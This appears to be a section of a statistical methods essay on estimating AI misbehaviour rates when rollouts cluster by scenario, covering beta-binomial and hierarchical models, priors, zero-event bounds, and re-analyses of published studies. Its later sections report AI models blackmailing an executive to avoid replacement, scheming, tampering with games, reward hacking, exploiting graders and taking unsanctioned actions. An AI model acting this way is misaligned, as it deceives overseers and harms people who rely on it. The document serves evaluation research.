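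| Rate in a new scenario | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.62 | Beta-binomial, maximum likelihood | Logistic, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% | 25% | 23% |
| 1% to 10% | 18% | 22% | 28% |
| 10% to 50% | 20% | 28% | 26% |
| 50% to 90% | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| Above 90% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The ranges differ in width, so the U shape is easier to see per percentage point. In the maximum-likelihood beta fit, the lowest percentage point has a probability of 25%. The points from 50% to 90% average less than 0.5% each, and those above 90% average about 0.7% each. Under this fit, many scenarios have almost no misbehaviour, a smaller group has nearly certain misbehaviour, and few have rates near the average of 28.4%.

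A 95% prediction interval for the sixth scenario runs from about 0% to 97%. Writing more scenarios would narrow the interval for the average rate, but the prediction interval would stay wide because it reflects real differences between scenarios. A company deploying the model in one new setting needs the prediction, while a regulator estimating total harm across many settings needs the average. The prediction is also less certain than the table implies, because each column treats its fitted parameters as exact.

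### The prior on the spread

Five scenarios give only a rough estimate of the spread between them, so the prior on that spread can strongly influence the result of a Bayesian analysis.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) compares priors for the standard deviation between schools, using data on coaching for a school admissions test. With eight schools, a uniform prior gave a reasonable posterior, mostly below 20 points. The inverse-gamma prior, then a popular way to express ignorance, was concentrated near zero and largely determined the posterior. With only three schools, even the uniform prior failed, because the posterior included unrealistically large standard deviations. A half-Cauchy prior worked better. It is highest at zero and falls off slowly, so it discourages extreme values without ruling them out.

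Gelman recommends starting with the uniform prior when there are at least about five groups. With fewer groups, or when more prior information is desirable, he recommends the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, with a scale that is "high but not off the scale". He also advises checking whether the posterior makes sense and changing the prior if it does not. An evaluation with five scenarios is near his cutoff, and he worries that the uniform prior overestimates the spread with four or five groups.

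Later work broadly supports him. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for the half-Cauchy as a default in place of the inverse-gamma. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

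Comparing two priors on σ in the logistic model shows how much the choice of prior matters for the five scenarios. One is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.5, which puts 95% of its probability on values below about 1. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), AISI's framework for analysing evaluations, uses this prior for differences between tasks in one of its models. The other is a half-Cauchy with scale 2.5, which follows Gelman's advice, since a σ of 2.5 already spreads most scenarios' rates between 1% and 99%.

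| Prior on σ | Most probable σ | New scenarios below 1% | New scenarios above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 1.5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 2.7 | 18% | 6% |

With the half-normal prior, the model predicts that almost no scenarios have rates near 0% or 100%, although one of the five tested scenarios had no misbehaviour and another had a rate of 90%. More rollouts would not help, and even with 50 scenarios as varied as these five, the prior would lower the estimate of σ from 3.2 to about 2.6. The prior has less effect in HiBayES because that model has a separate beta distribution to account for extra variation.

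Priors regarded as vague defaults for the beta-binomial model also differ considerably. Bowyer and colleagues gave α + β an exponential prior with mean 1, which implies a prior median of 0.59 for ρ. Stan's tutorial requires α + β to exceed 1, which is sensible for baseball but rules out any ρ above 0.5. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gave α and β separate exponential priors with mean 10,000. On the five scenarios, the posterior medians for ρ under these priors are about 0.54, 0.44 and 0.39, in that order. The average rate is less sensitive to the prior, with a 95% credible interval of about 11% to 60% under the prior from Bowyer and colleagues and 10% to 52% under Stan's. Both intervals are narrower than the 4% to 80% from the t distribution on the log-odds scale, because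 the beta-binomial model also assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* puts its prior directly on ρ, which makes the assumption easier for readers to judge.

A strong prior can determine the conclusion. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models on three tasks. The second model was better by 2.5 points on one task and equal on the others. A bootstrap interval for the difference included zero, while a beta-binomial model with strong priors correctly found the second model better. But those priors were equivalent to about 4,000 extra observations per task, centred on 50% for the first model and 52.5% for the second, so they already favoured the second model. If both priors had been centred on 50%, the estimated difference would have shrunk from 1.3 points to 0.1. In the five invented scenarios, a prior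 equivalent to 4,000 observations and centred on 50% would put the estimated rate for scenario E at 48%, even though the behaviour appeared in none of its 200 rollouts.

### When scenarios are not exchangeable

Partial pooling assumes that the scenarios are exchangeable, which means that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher rate in one scenario than in another. The actual rates can still differ greatly.

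The assumption fails if, for example, scenarios A and B contain a threat of replacement and the evaluator expects threats to increase misbehaviour. Pooling all five would then pull the threatening scenarios down and the others up, and the prediction for a sixth scenario would ignore whether it contains a threat. The usual remedy is to add the known difference to the model:

ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = γ + δx_i + u_i

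Here x_i is 1 if scenario i contains a threat and 0 otherwise, and δ is the effect of the threat on the log-odds. The scenarios now have to be exchangeable only after allowing for the threat. But with two threatening scenarios and three others, the data contain little information about δ, so its prior matters too.

The untested scenario must also be exchangeable with the tested ones. This assumption fails if the evaluator kept rewriting the tested scenarios until they produced misbehaviour, and no choice of prior for σ corrects the resulting selection bias.

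The exchangeability assumption can also make intervals narrower than clustered standard errors would. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether presenting a prompt as an evaluation changed how models responded, and fitted a logistic regression with a random effect for each test item. The regression's credible intervals were narrower than the intervals based on clustered standard errors. The paper attributes this partly to the exchangeability assumption and partly to an approximation that understates uncertainty in small samples.

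Evaluators can test some of these choices by comparing how well different statistical models predict held-out results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, fitted models with and without partial pooling across tasks and used this method to choose one with pooling. But holding out single results tests predictions for the same five tasks, so it provides little evidence about how well the model would predict results on a sixth task.

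### HiBayES

AISI's framework handles evaluations with several levels, such as repeated attempts at questions that belong to subjects within broader domains. Its most relevant example for propensity evaluations uses the agent benchmark GAIA. Luettgau and colleagues collected 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task in each configuration. On most tasks, models either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model with a random effect for each task fitted this pattern worse than a beta-binomial model that also gave each combination of model, task and settings its own success rate. The measure of fit estimates accuracy on new data and penalizes complexity. They recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations in general, and the spread of misbehaviour rates in the running example is consistent with that advice.

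The gains are less clear in their examples with thousands of questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding questions (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (interval 83% to 85%). The ordinary formula gives nearly the same intervals. Luettgau and colleagues describe conventional error bars as too narrow by comparison, but their charts show one standard error for the conventional bars and 95% intervals for the hierarchical model. The 95% intervals would be wider even if the two methods agreed exactly. Pooling hardly moves estimates with this much data, as expected from the shrinkage weight.

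The model did change the overall score, from about 78% when every question counts equally to a value halfway between the two domain scores. Averaging the two domain scores gives almost the same number, about 66%. The width of the overall interval is more doubtful because it depends on the spread between domains, which was estimated from only two. The prior on that spread was a half-normal with scale 0.1, but the domains are about 1.8 apart in log-odds.

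Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models' performance as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Evaluators with few scenarios should avoid this rule, because too little data on one model can make its interval wide enough to contain the other's even when the models perform differently.

The framework also takes more work than computing a standard error. Users have to choose priors, check that they imply plausible data, and confirm that the sampler has converged.

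### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues fitted generalized linear mixed models (logistic models with random effects) to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of questions) that were similar to a simple average but had narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging repeated attempts at each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

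The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, and NIST reports it for models that are "well specified". The approach offers some ways to check those assumptions, but the checks work best with many questions, and five scenarios are too few to tell whether log-odds follow a normal distribution.

Mixed models also provide information that an average does not. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. On each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%, but their results were more consistent within each question and varied more between questions on word problems about tables than on logical fallacies. The table problems therefore have the higher ρ, and repeating them adds less information.

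### Finding clusters from the text

The models described so far require the evaluator to know which observations belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the groups from the wording of the prompts. Their method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and merges the closest prompts into clusters. The number of clusters is uncertain, so the method tries many values and gives more weight to those that fit the results better. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the cluster rates.

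They tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts, and they ran every prompt 25 times on two small models. Their method reduced average prediction error on held-out data by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the clusters. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The same check would suit scenarios a language model has written in bulk, where near-duplicates are hard to spot by hand.

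The intervals should be read with more caution. One set of attacks tried to make models produce hidden control codes for a computer terminal. For one model, the simple method estimated a success rate of 31%, with an interval of 22% to 40%. The clustering method estimated 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%, even though it counted fewer independent prompts. Its interval is so narrow because the statistical model gives each cluster its own unrelated prior, so it never estimates how much clusters differ or allows for clusters missing from the benchmark. In effect, the interval supports a claim about the attacks in this benchmark, not about a wider population of attacks. When people labelled the clusters instead, the estimate was 20%, outside the 24% to 28% interval.

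Llewellyn and colleagues assume that prompts in one cluster have the same success rate, though they acknowledge that the rates may differ and suggest relaxing the assumption in future work. The assumption is strong for propensity evaluations, because an embedding might well put two versions of a scenario in the same cluster even if they differ in a detail that changes behaviour, such as the tool names in Sehwag and colleagues' tests.

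## What zero misbehaviour across many rollouts shows

Scenario E in the running example produced no misbehaviour in 200 rollouts, but a hierarchical model can still estimate its rate using data from the other four scenarios. Sometimes, though, no scenario produces any misbehaviour. Suppose an evaluator runs a different AI model through 10 scenarios, 100 times each, sees no misbehaviour and reports "0 of 1,000". The ordinary and clustered standard errors are then both zero, even though a model that occasionally misbehaves could easily have produced the same result.

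### The rule of three

If each rollout independently has a probability p of misbehaviour, the probability of n clean rollouts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 rollouts, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such evaluations would have no misbehaviour in any rollout.

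James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of its examples. Radiologists gave a new contrast agent to 167 patients and saw no serious reactions. The old agent caused them in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. By the rule, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times the old one's, so the absence of reactions was no evidence that it was safer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about complication rates of zero, and restricted it to samples of more than 30. For n = 10, 3/n is 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

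### What each bound is a bound on

The 0.3% is an upper bound on the model's average rate of misbehaviour in these ten scenarios. It holds even if the rate differs between scenarios, because a tempting scenario would very probably have produced at least one case in its 100 rollouts. The bound does not apply to scenarios outside the test. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline for auditing AI systems with generated conversations, points out that the audit's rate cannot reflect kinds of situations that the generator never produced.

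For a claim about a wider population of scenarios, the cautious approach is to count scenarios. All ten were clean, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, on the share of scenarios in the population that would produce misbehaviour at least once in 100 rollouts. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across the population can't be higher than that share, so 26% is also an upper bound on the average rate. This calculation needs no estimate of ρ, but it assumes that the evaluator drew the ten scenarios independently from the population.

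A scenario can also come back clean by luck, so the bound is weaker for scenarios with low rates.

| Misbehaviour rate in a scenario | Chance of 100 clean rollouts | Upper bound on the share of scenarios with at least this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 26% |
| 3% | 5% | 27% |
| 1% | 37% | 41% |
| 0.3% | 74% | 100% |

More rollouts per scenario would bring the lower rows closer to 26%. Only more scenarios would bring the 26% down.

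Luck of this kind is common when evaluators run each prompt only a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran safety prompts three times each and saw no failure in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a Qwen model gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 prompts in five attempts each, but 790 of those prompts (16%) produced one when the model was given 150 attempts at each. The overall rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five attempts per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate across these prompts, but not to identify which prompts were safe.

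*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of bound for a real zero result. The study tested whether an automated grader starts rejecting correct code when it loses network access. The grader rejected none of 281 patches (code changes) that it had previously accepted. But for 222 of them, losing the network did not change how the grader ran, so those patches could not have revealed a problem. That left 59 patches, written for 25 programming tasks. If the patches are independent, the upper bound on the share of patches rejected is 4.95%. If the tasks are independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. Neither bound rules out the 3% rejection rate that the study set out to test for.

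Counting all 281 patches would have wrongly lowered the bound to 1.1%. Propensity evaluators can make the same mistake by counting rollouts in which the model never had the opportunity to misbehave. Missing data also affect the bound. Ding and colleagues could not evaluate another 13 patches of the relevant kind, and if the grader had rejected all of them, the bound by patch would have risen to 27%.

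### How often an unsafe model looks clean

The two bounds for "0 of 1,000" are far apart because they correspond to opposite assumptions about ρ. The 0.3% would apply to the whole population only if ρ were 0, and the average rate could be as high as 26% only if ρ were 1. The beta-binomial model covers the values in between. Under this model, the probability that all m rollouts of one scenario are clean is

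P(0 of m) = B(α, β + m) / B(α, β) = [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)]

The probability that all k scenarios are clean is this number to the power k.

Suppose the model's true average rate is 1% and ρ is 0.3. Then α + β = 1/0.3 − 1 = 2.33, which gives α = 0.023 and β = 2.31. One scenario has a 91.07% chance of producing 100 clean rollouts, so the chance that ten scenarios all do is 0.9107¹⁰, or about 39%. If all 1,000 rollouts were independent, the chance would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The difference is so large because about 87% of scenarios in this distribution have rates below 0.1% and only about 3% have rates above 10%, so ten scenarios can easily include none of the dangerous ones.

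Kaur states the general result that any positive ρ raises the chance of observing no misbehaviour. For example, if every scenario has a misbehaviour rate of 1%, the chance that 100 rollouts are all clean is 37%. If half the scenarios have a rate of 0% and half a rate of 2%, the average is still 1%, but the chance that 100 rollouts of a randomly chosen scenario are all clean is 57%, the average of 100% for the first half and 13% for the second.

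For 10 scenarios with 100 rollouts each, the table gives the chance of observing no misbehaviour when the average rate is 1%, and the 95% upper bound on the average rate when no misbehaviour is observed.

| ρ | Chance of a clean result | Upper bound on the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 3.2% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |

Kaur mainly asks how far a clean result should change a reader's mind, which depends on how probable that result is under two competing harm rates. If the trials are independent, a clean result can be strong evidence. For example, when comparing a harm rate of 1% with an alternative of 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether.

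Clustering removes most of that evidence. Suppose a reader considers average misbehaviour rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, then sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the 0.5% rate would be about 154 times as likely as the 1% rate. If they came from 10 scenarios with a ρ of 0.3, it would be only 1.6 times as likely.

### Exact intervals and effective sample size

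Putting the effective sample size into the rule of three gives the wrong upper bound, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, which does not determine the probability of seeing no cases at all. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect of 30.7 reduces 1,000 rollouts to an effective sample size of about 33, and the exact formula then gives an upper bound of 8.8%. The beta-binomial bound is 3.2%, so the error is on the cautious side here.

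Kaur objects to such shortcuts because an effective sample size is not a count of trials. Kaur instead recommends computing the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval on the actual counts and giving a second interval that allows for clustering.

Official practice is less strict. The rules for US health surveys in Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, use Clopper-Pearson intervals computed on effective sample sizes. The simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* also support similar adjusted intervals. They used Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals instead, on clustered data with an average rate of 90% and a ρ of about 0.1. Coverage was close to 95% once the intervals allowed for both the effective sample size and the number of clusters. The shortcut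 therefore seems workable for ordinary proportions, but those simulations did not test an average rate near zero, where observing no misbehaviour is likely.

When there are zero events, analysts following the health statistics rules use the actual sample size instead of the effective sample size and flag the result for a statistician to review. Parker and colleagues explain that the effective sample size is undefined in this case because the estimated variance is zero. For "0 of 1,000", using the actual sample size gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0% to 0.37%, as if there were no clustering. The statistician's review is essential because an evaluator who copies the calculation without it gets the most optimistic answer available.

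### Why the data contain no estimate of ρ

The analysis-of-variance formula for ρ divides the between-scenario variance by the total variance. When every score is 0, both variances are zero, so ρ is undefined. Resampling whole scenarios doesn't help, because every resample is also all zeros.

Zero variance across ten clean scenarios is only weak evidence that scenarios are alike. An evaluator would see this result if the model never misbehaved anywhere, but would also have an 82% chance of seeing it if the model misbehaved every time in one scenario out of 50 and never in the others. Scenarios would not differ at all in the first case, while in the second all the variation would be between scenarios.

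A more elaborate model does not solve the problem, and the software may fail or give a misleadingly precise answer. In *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis*, which compared two skin drugs, a beta-binomial model failed to converge where neither group had any events. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* found that Bayesian binomial regression usually gave very narrow intervals in such cases. A risk of zero corresponds to a coefficient of minus infinity, which pulls the estimate downwards, and the paper advises caution with the results.

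In a Bayesian analysis, the prior largely determines the conclusion. Winkler and colleagues compared several priors that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance. For zero events in ten independent trials, the 95% upper limit ranged from almost zero to 23.8%. They recommend a prior based on real knowledge instead. For the contrast agent, a prior centred on the old agent's risk lowered the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%, but most of that reduction came from assuming that the new agent resembled the old one.

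An evaluator can borrow a value of ρ, as Qiu did. The value could come, for instance, from other models' results on the same scenarios. This is better than guessing, but a value from models that misbehaved often may not suit a model that rarely does. Giving the bound for several values of ρ, as in the table above, lets readers see how much the bound depends on ρ.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the supposedly cautious rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using an estimate based on medical experts' knowledge. Similarly, if an evaluator took the upper bound of 26% as the old model's misbehaviour rate, a new model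 with a rate of 10% would look like an improvement, even though the old model had never misbehaved in testing.

### What developers have reported

Kaur reviewed nine developer documents published between 2023 and 2025. The documents lack information about dependence, and Kaur found only one result in them with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts were flagged, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. According to the card, about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were problematic, which is an example of clustering. If all the responses had been harmless, the upper bound would have been 0.9% counting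 prompts and 0.18% counting responses.

Kaur proposes a reporting template for clean results. These are the entries that concern clustering, adapted to scenarios and filled in for the example.

| Field | Entry for "0 of 1,000" |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One rollout |
| Number of trials | 1,000 |
| Cases of misbehaviour | 0 |
| Rollouts per scenario | 100 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.3, assumed |
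| Effective sample size | 33 |
| Exact upper bound on the actual counts | 0.3% |
| Upper bound adjusted for clustering | 3.2% |

The template has a field for either a ρ estimated from the run or an upper limit on ρ. A run with no misbehaviour can't provide an estimate, so the entry should give an upper limit and name its source. Adding the 26% bound calculated by scenario would give readers one figure for the wider population that does not depend on ρ.

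The template also includes how often the same procedure detects the behaviour in a model known to have it, a check Kaur calls a positive control. If that model misbehaves in eight of the ten scenarios, a clean result from a new model is informative. If it misbehaves in none of them, the scenarios may be unable to elicit the behaviour, and a thousand clean rollouts are no evidence that the new model is safer. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report this rate.

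## Published misbehaviour studies counted by scenario

Some of the best-known findings about AI misbehaviour come from a single scenario, and studies with thousands of rollouts often use only a few dozen scenarios. Many of their conclusions still hold when we count scenarios instead of rollouts, particularly comparisons between two versions of the same task. But their overall rates are usually much less precise than you would expect from the number of rollouts.

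### Designs from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception, published six tests of "scheming", which means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's overseers don't share. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) reports whether each model schemed at least once in up to 100 rollouts of a test. Five models schemed in at least one of the six tests.

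Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model that was about to be replaced could blackmail the executive responsible, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of 100 rollouts. The same year, Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. According to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs. All these runs used one chess setting.

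In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test later that month in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The software blogger Willison quotes the technical paper's count of 19 instances in 122 attempts at two challenges.

A safer test followed in September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes scenarios in which a language model simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system. The test measured supply-chain attacks, meaning tampering with software that other people rely on. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) also gives a rate of 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but it was tested fewer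 times.

Other studies from 2026 use more scenarios. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and ran each combination once. *Fig* (2026) presents a tool that builds scenarios with several interacting agents, and tests it on six behaviours with 15 episodes per scenario. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest by number of runs, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

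| Study | Behaviour | Scenarios | Rollouts per scenario | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meinke and colleagues | Scheming | 6 | Up to 100 | Five models schemed at least once |
| Lynch and colleagues | Blackmail | 1 for the headline rate | 100 | 96% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Palisade, reported by Ward | Tampering with a chess game | 1 | 123 for o1-preview | 88% (o3), 36% (o1-preview) |
| AISI, July incident | Unsanctioned action online | 2 | 61 on average | 19 instances in 122 attempts |
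| Kouremetis | Cheating on hacking tasks | 23 | 1 per model and instruction | 33.0% with ordinary instructions |
| AISI, September | Simulated supply-chain attacks | 10 in a follow-up | 5 in the follow-up | 29.2% overall (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *Fig* | Exploiting loopholes | 28 | 15 | 30.3% |
| Vaid | Reward hacking | 20 | Often 6 per condition | 33% in the first round of teamwork |
| Gray Swan | Reward hacking | 25, in 11 environments | 5 per variant | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |

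### From 20,111 agents to 20 problems

Vaid's agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which each problem has one faulty test that correct code fails. The instructions forbid agents to tailor their code to that test. Vaid drew 20 problems for the first experiment and used 17 or fewer of them in most of the others. A typical condition had 84 agents, six on each of 14 problems. The total of 20,111 counts each agent once for every round it played.

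With a ρ of 0.3, 20 problems give at most as much information about an average rate as 67 independent observations, however many agents work on them. The rate in the first round of teamwork was 133 of 408 agents, or 33%. Treating those agents as independent gives an interval of 28% to 37%. But they worked on only 17 problems, about 24 agents to each, and with a ρ of 0.3 the interval would be about 19% to 46%.

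One of Vaid's results suggests that even this may be too narrow. The largest experiment placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat first appeared, in networks where honest agents gave no warning. On the second problem, the count was 0 of 3,055, a total that includes about 764 agents once in each of four rounds. Counting agents gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the cheating rate, but counting problems, of which there is only one here, gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of problems that would lead agents to cheat. The zero count is therefore almost no evidence about how agents would behave on a third problem.

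Agents in a network also influence one another, unlike ordinary rollouts. In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, the exploit spread within 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated. That percentage comes from a single outbreak, and it might have been zero if the first agent had missed the flaw. Running a second group of 100 would reveal much more about how often outbreaks happen than adding 100 agents to the same group.

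### What the published error bars count

Vaid's charts show Wilson intervals, which treat each agent as independent. The hypothesis tests account better for dependence between agents, because they compare agents that worked on the same problem.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a small language model that gives harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on narrow bad advice. The paper explicitly defines its unit of inference as a cluster made up of one unique prompt and all its answers. After this training, 27.7% of 2,100 answers to 83 prompts were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers were independent, the interval would be 25.8% to 29.6%.

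Nadaf sampled the questions very unevenly, drawing 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and four to each of the others for each of three training runs. The eight standard questions therefore supply 1,200 of the 2,100 answers, more than half.

The intervals in *Fig* are also much wider than independent episodes would produce. The table compares the published intervals with those the ordinary formula gives for the same rates. The design effect is the squared ratio of the published width to the formula width.

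| Result | Runs | Scenarios or prompts | Published interval | Interval for independent runs | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, misaligned answers | 2,100 | 83 | 21.3% to 34.6% | 25.8% to 29.6% | 12 |
| *Fig*, exploiting loopholes | 369 | 27 | 19.2% to 42.2% | 25.6% to 35.0% | 6.0 |
| *Fig*, deception | 389 | 28 | 41.8% to 67.7% | 49.9% to 59.7% | 6.9 |
| *Fig*, sabotage | 470 | 32 | 30.4% to 55.7% | 38.6% to 47.6% | 8.0 |
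| *Fig*, covert coordination | 264 | 19 | 5.3% to 22.5% | 9.2% to 17.4% | 4.4 |

For the five undesirable behaviours in *Fig*, which also include betrayal, these widths imply a ρ between about 0.26 and 0.51. This range is close to the rough figure of 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.1 in the data from Järviniemi and colleagues, and is based on many more scenarios. *Fig* also reports how many scenarios produced the behaviour at all: 20 of 28 for exploiting loopholes and 8 of 24 for covert coordination. Few other studies give this count, though it takes one extra column and shows whether a rate comes from most scenarios or from a few.

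### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has the clearest published structure of these studies. Its total number of runs depends on how many variants each scenario has. With one variant per scenario and five runs per variant, each model would have 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% is not, so at least some scenarios have more than one variant. If every scenario had the same number, each would need at least eight to produce scores such as 4.1%, 18.6% and 62.8%, for a total of at least 1,000 runs per model. Unequal numbers of variants could produce the same scores with fewer runs.

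Faisal gives the range for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is as wide as one from about 140 independent runs. A Wilson interval for 1,000 independent runs would be 3.0% to 5.5%, less than half as wide.

Differences between scenarios are the likely explanation. The published width corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points, which for 25 scenarios implies a standard deviation of about 8.4 points between their rates. A model could produce this spread by never cheating in 19 scenarios and cheating at rates of 35%, 20%, 17.5%, 10%, 10% and 10% in the other six. Those rates average 4.1% across all 25 scenarios, and resampling whole scenarios gives an interval of roughly 1% to 8%. The published interval is also lopsided, extending 2.9 points below the score and 3.7 above. Resampling produces this shape because drawing the worst scenario three times raises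 the average more than missing it lowers the average.

If the test has only slightly more than 125 runs, resampling individual runs would give a similar range, so that is another possible explanation. Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, so other researchers can check how unevenly the cheating is spread.

Neither method accounts for the grouping of scenarios into 11 environments. If scenarios in the same environment had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 18% larger.

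Many of the rankings can be checked without knowing every model's interval. For a given average cheating rate p, the standard error is largest when a model always cheats in some scenarios and never in the others. With 25 scenarios, this maximum is √(p(1 − p)/24), or about 10 percentage points for a model that cheats half the time. The table uses the maximum for every model except Claude Opus 5.5, whose published range implies a standard error of 1.7 points. The comparisons assume that two models don't tend to cheat in opposite scenarios.

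| Comparison | Scores | Gap (points) | Largest standard error of the gap | Does the order survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 | 0.8% and 50.9% | 50.1 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1% and 62.8% | 58.7 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 4.1% and 14.1% | 10.0 | 7.3 | Uncertain |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 3.9 | 5.8 | Uncertain |
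| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3 | 2.5 | Uncertain |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 11.9 | 14.2 | Uncertain |

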